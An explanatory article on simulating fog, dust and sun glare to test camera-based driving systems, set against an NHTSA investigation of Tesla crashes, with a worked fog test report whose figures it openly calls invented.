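Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them, including the details of each crash, to 23 September. The answer on detection distances was still due on 12 August. Tesla executives said in April that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the problem. Transport Topics reports that Tesla has settled the lawsuit brought by Story's daughter. The investigation could lead to a recall (Carrier Management, 2026), but by early December 2026 NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

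### What altered images could have represented

The investigation covers conditions that a car cannot deal with using its own equipment. NHTSA notes that wipers can handle general rain and headlights can handle darkness. Rain, one of the main conditions in both DeepTest and DeepRoad, is therefore mostly outside the investigation's scope.

Fog is the easiest of the three conditions to simulate, because the tester can calculate it with an equation based on distance and visibility. The same equation can approximate airborne dust if the tester makes the haze brown and varies its thickness. But dust may begin abruptly, and in the original four crashes the cars had just entered an area of poor visibility. The tester therefore needs a sequence of images in which the haze thickens as the car moves forward, because separate images can't show how quickly the software reacts to the change.

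Sun glare is harder to simulate. The tester can calculate the sun's position from the time, the place and the car's heading, and at Rimrock the sun was close to setting. But adding a bright spot to the picture doesn't reproduce all of the glare's effects. Strong light scatters in the windscreen and lens, and can push a large part of the sensor to its maximum value, which erases all detail there.

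Testers may also need to simulate a camera's raw sensor values instead of editing processed images. Tesla said in 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which NHTSA describes as a capability meant to eliminate the effect of glare on the cameras. The name suggests that it works from those raw values.

The seed images matter as much as the weather effects applied to them. A suite built from ordinary motorway recordings would contain no crashed cars or people standing in the road, and synthetic glare would not add any. To represent Rimrock, the tester would have to start with a scene that includes the hazard, either staged on a test track or built in a simulator.

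DeepRoad's rule would not have helped either, because a car that steered exactly as it would in clear weather would pass even if it hit the 4Runner. A better rule compares the distance at which the system can detect a stopped vehicle with the distance the car needs to stop. At 110 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay needs about 97 m. The system should slow the car and warn the driver before its detection distance falls below that. Images can test whether the warning appears, but testing whether drivers respond to it in time requires an experiment with people.

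### A worked test report for fog

This example shows what a tester could report for a single condition. All the results are invented.

The claim is that a camera-based lane-keeping system keeps the car in its lane on rural roads at 50 km/h, in daytime fog with a visibility of 100 m or more, and that in thicker fog it warns the driver at least five seconds before the car leaves the lane.

The tester uses 600 seed frames from the car's own camera, each from a different stretch of road. All come from overcast days, so they contain no hard shadows. A LiDAR scanner recorded the distances. The developers used neither these roads nor this fog program in training.

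**Severity.** The fog equation produces three versions of each frame, with visibilities of 200, 100 and 50 m.

To check that the images are valid, a program first rejects those with impossible jumps in fog density. Two people then check whether they can still see where the road goes in the remaining images. If they can't, the image is used in a separate test of the driver warning.

A test passes if the steering angle, measured at the front wheels, stays within 0.8 degrees of the angle for the clear image. At 50 km/h, an error of that size moves the car about half a metre sideways in one second.

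People inspect every violation and mark it as a false alarm if the synthetic fog is faulty or if the steering angles with and without the fog would both have been safe.

**Closed-loop test.** The system drives 100 simulated routes at each visibility, and the simulator supplies exact distances for the fog.

| | 200 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog coefficient β, per metre | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
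| Valid images, out of 600 | 590 (98%) | 580 (97%) | 540 (90%) |
| Violations | 9 | 45 | 130 |
| False alarms among them | 4 | 16 | 22 |
| Confirmed failures, as a share of valid images | 0.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Simulated drives that left the lane, out of 100 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Of these, drives with a warning in time | – | 0 | 11 |

The system fails both parts of the claim. At 100 m, two drives left the lane, although most of the steering errors in the offline test evidently did not last long enough to matter. At 50 m, the system gave no timely warning in six of the 17 drives that left the lane. None of the 100 drives at 200 m failed, but the failure rate there could still be as high as about 3% per drive, so the developer would need many more drives to support a claim with a 200 m limit.

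At 200 other places, the tester compares the system's failures in real fog, with a visibility of about 100 m, and in synthetic fog of the same density added to images from a clear drive. The system fails at 12 places in real fog and 10 in synthetic fog, but only five places are in both groups. The steering angle also differs by more than 0.8 degrees at three places between the first clear drive and a second one, so fog may not explain all the differences between the real and synthetic results.

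The failure rates of 5% and 6% are close, although the 95% confidence interval for real fog runs from about 3% to 10%. The tester can therefore report that the synthetic rate was roughly right for this system, camera and visibility. The list of failing places is much less reliable, because it misses seven of the 12 places where the system failed in real fog.
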